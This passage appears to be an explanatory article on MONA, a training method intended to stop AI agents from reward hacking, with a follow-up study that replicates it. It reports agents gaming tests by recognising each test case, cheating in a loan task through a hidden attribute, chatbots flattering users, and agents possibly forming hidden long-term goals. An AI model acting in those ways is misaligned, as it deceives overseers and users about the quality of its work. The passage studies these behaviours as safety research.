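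The overseer should therefore judge whether an action seems useful, without checking its eventual result. The safest approach is to judge whether the action would help the overseer complete the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most. A less restrictive approach is to judge how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without observing what the agent does next. The riskiest is to use the real outcome, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market would be riskier than a single overseer. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, so the overseer would reward the cheating without understanding it.

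### What MONA gives up

An agent that learns only from approved steps cannot discover a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Such an agent can still exceed the overseer's ability, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could still notice most cheating and correct the reward.

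MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. A chatbot that flatters the user in one reply is another example. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to do serious harm. They can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead, which usually improves performance but gives it more opportunities to cheat.

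In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that a harmful plan might look best to the overseer at every step. An agent might also develop long-term goals that its training never rewarded, then take a single action that commits it to pursuing them later. A commenter on the 2025 post *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* raised a similar concern about training for short-term goals, but rejected MONA mainly because it would make the agent less capable.

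Readers of the MONA post questioned whether the method would be useful in practice. One suggested that agents would learn actions that impressed the judges but accomplished nothing. The reply was that an overseer who approves a wrong click while the agent books a restaurant can approve a correction at the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. Another reader asked why the overseer should not choose the actions directly. The reply was that true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks, so the agent had improved on the model it started from. This is weaker evidence in the programming task, where the model was instructed to act as a bad programmer. A third reader wanted tests on tasks that had not been selected for being easy to cheat. The researchers said they had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement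 learning to work on language models.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the camera task. In the original project's released data, neural-network agents cheated 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 0 per cent with MONA. The MONA agents did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. This confirms the published figures but does not independently repeat the training.

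Heath also replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that has learned almost nothing has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show whether learned approval would remain safe with a competent agent.
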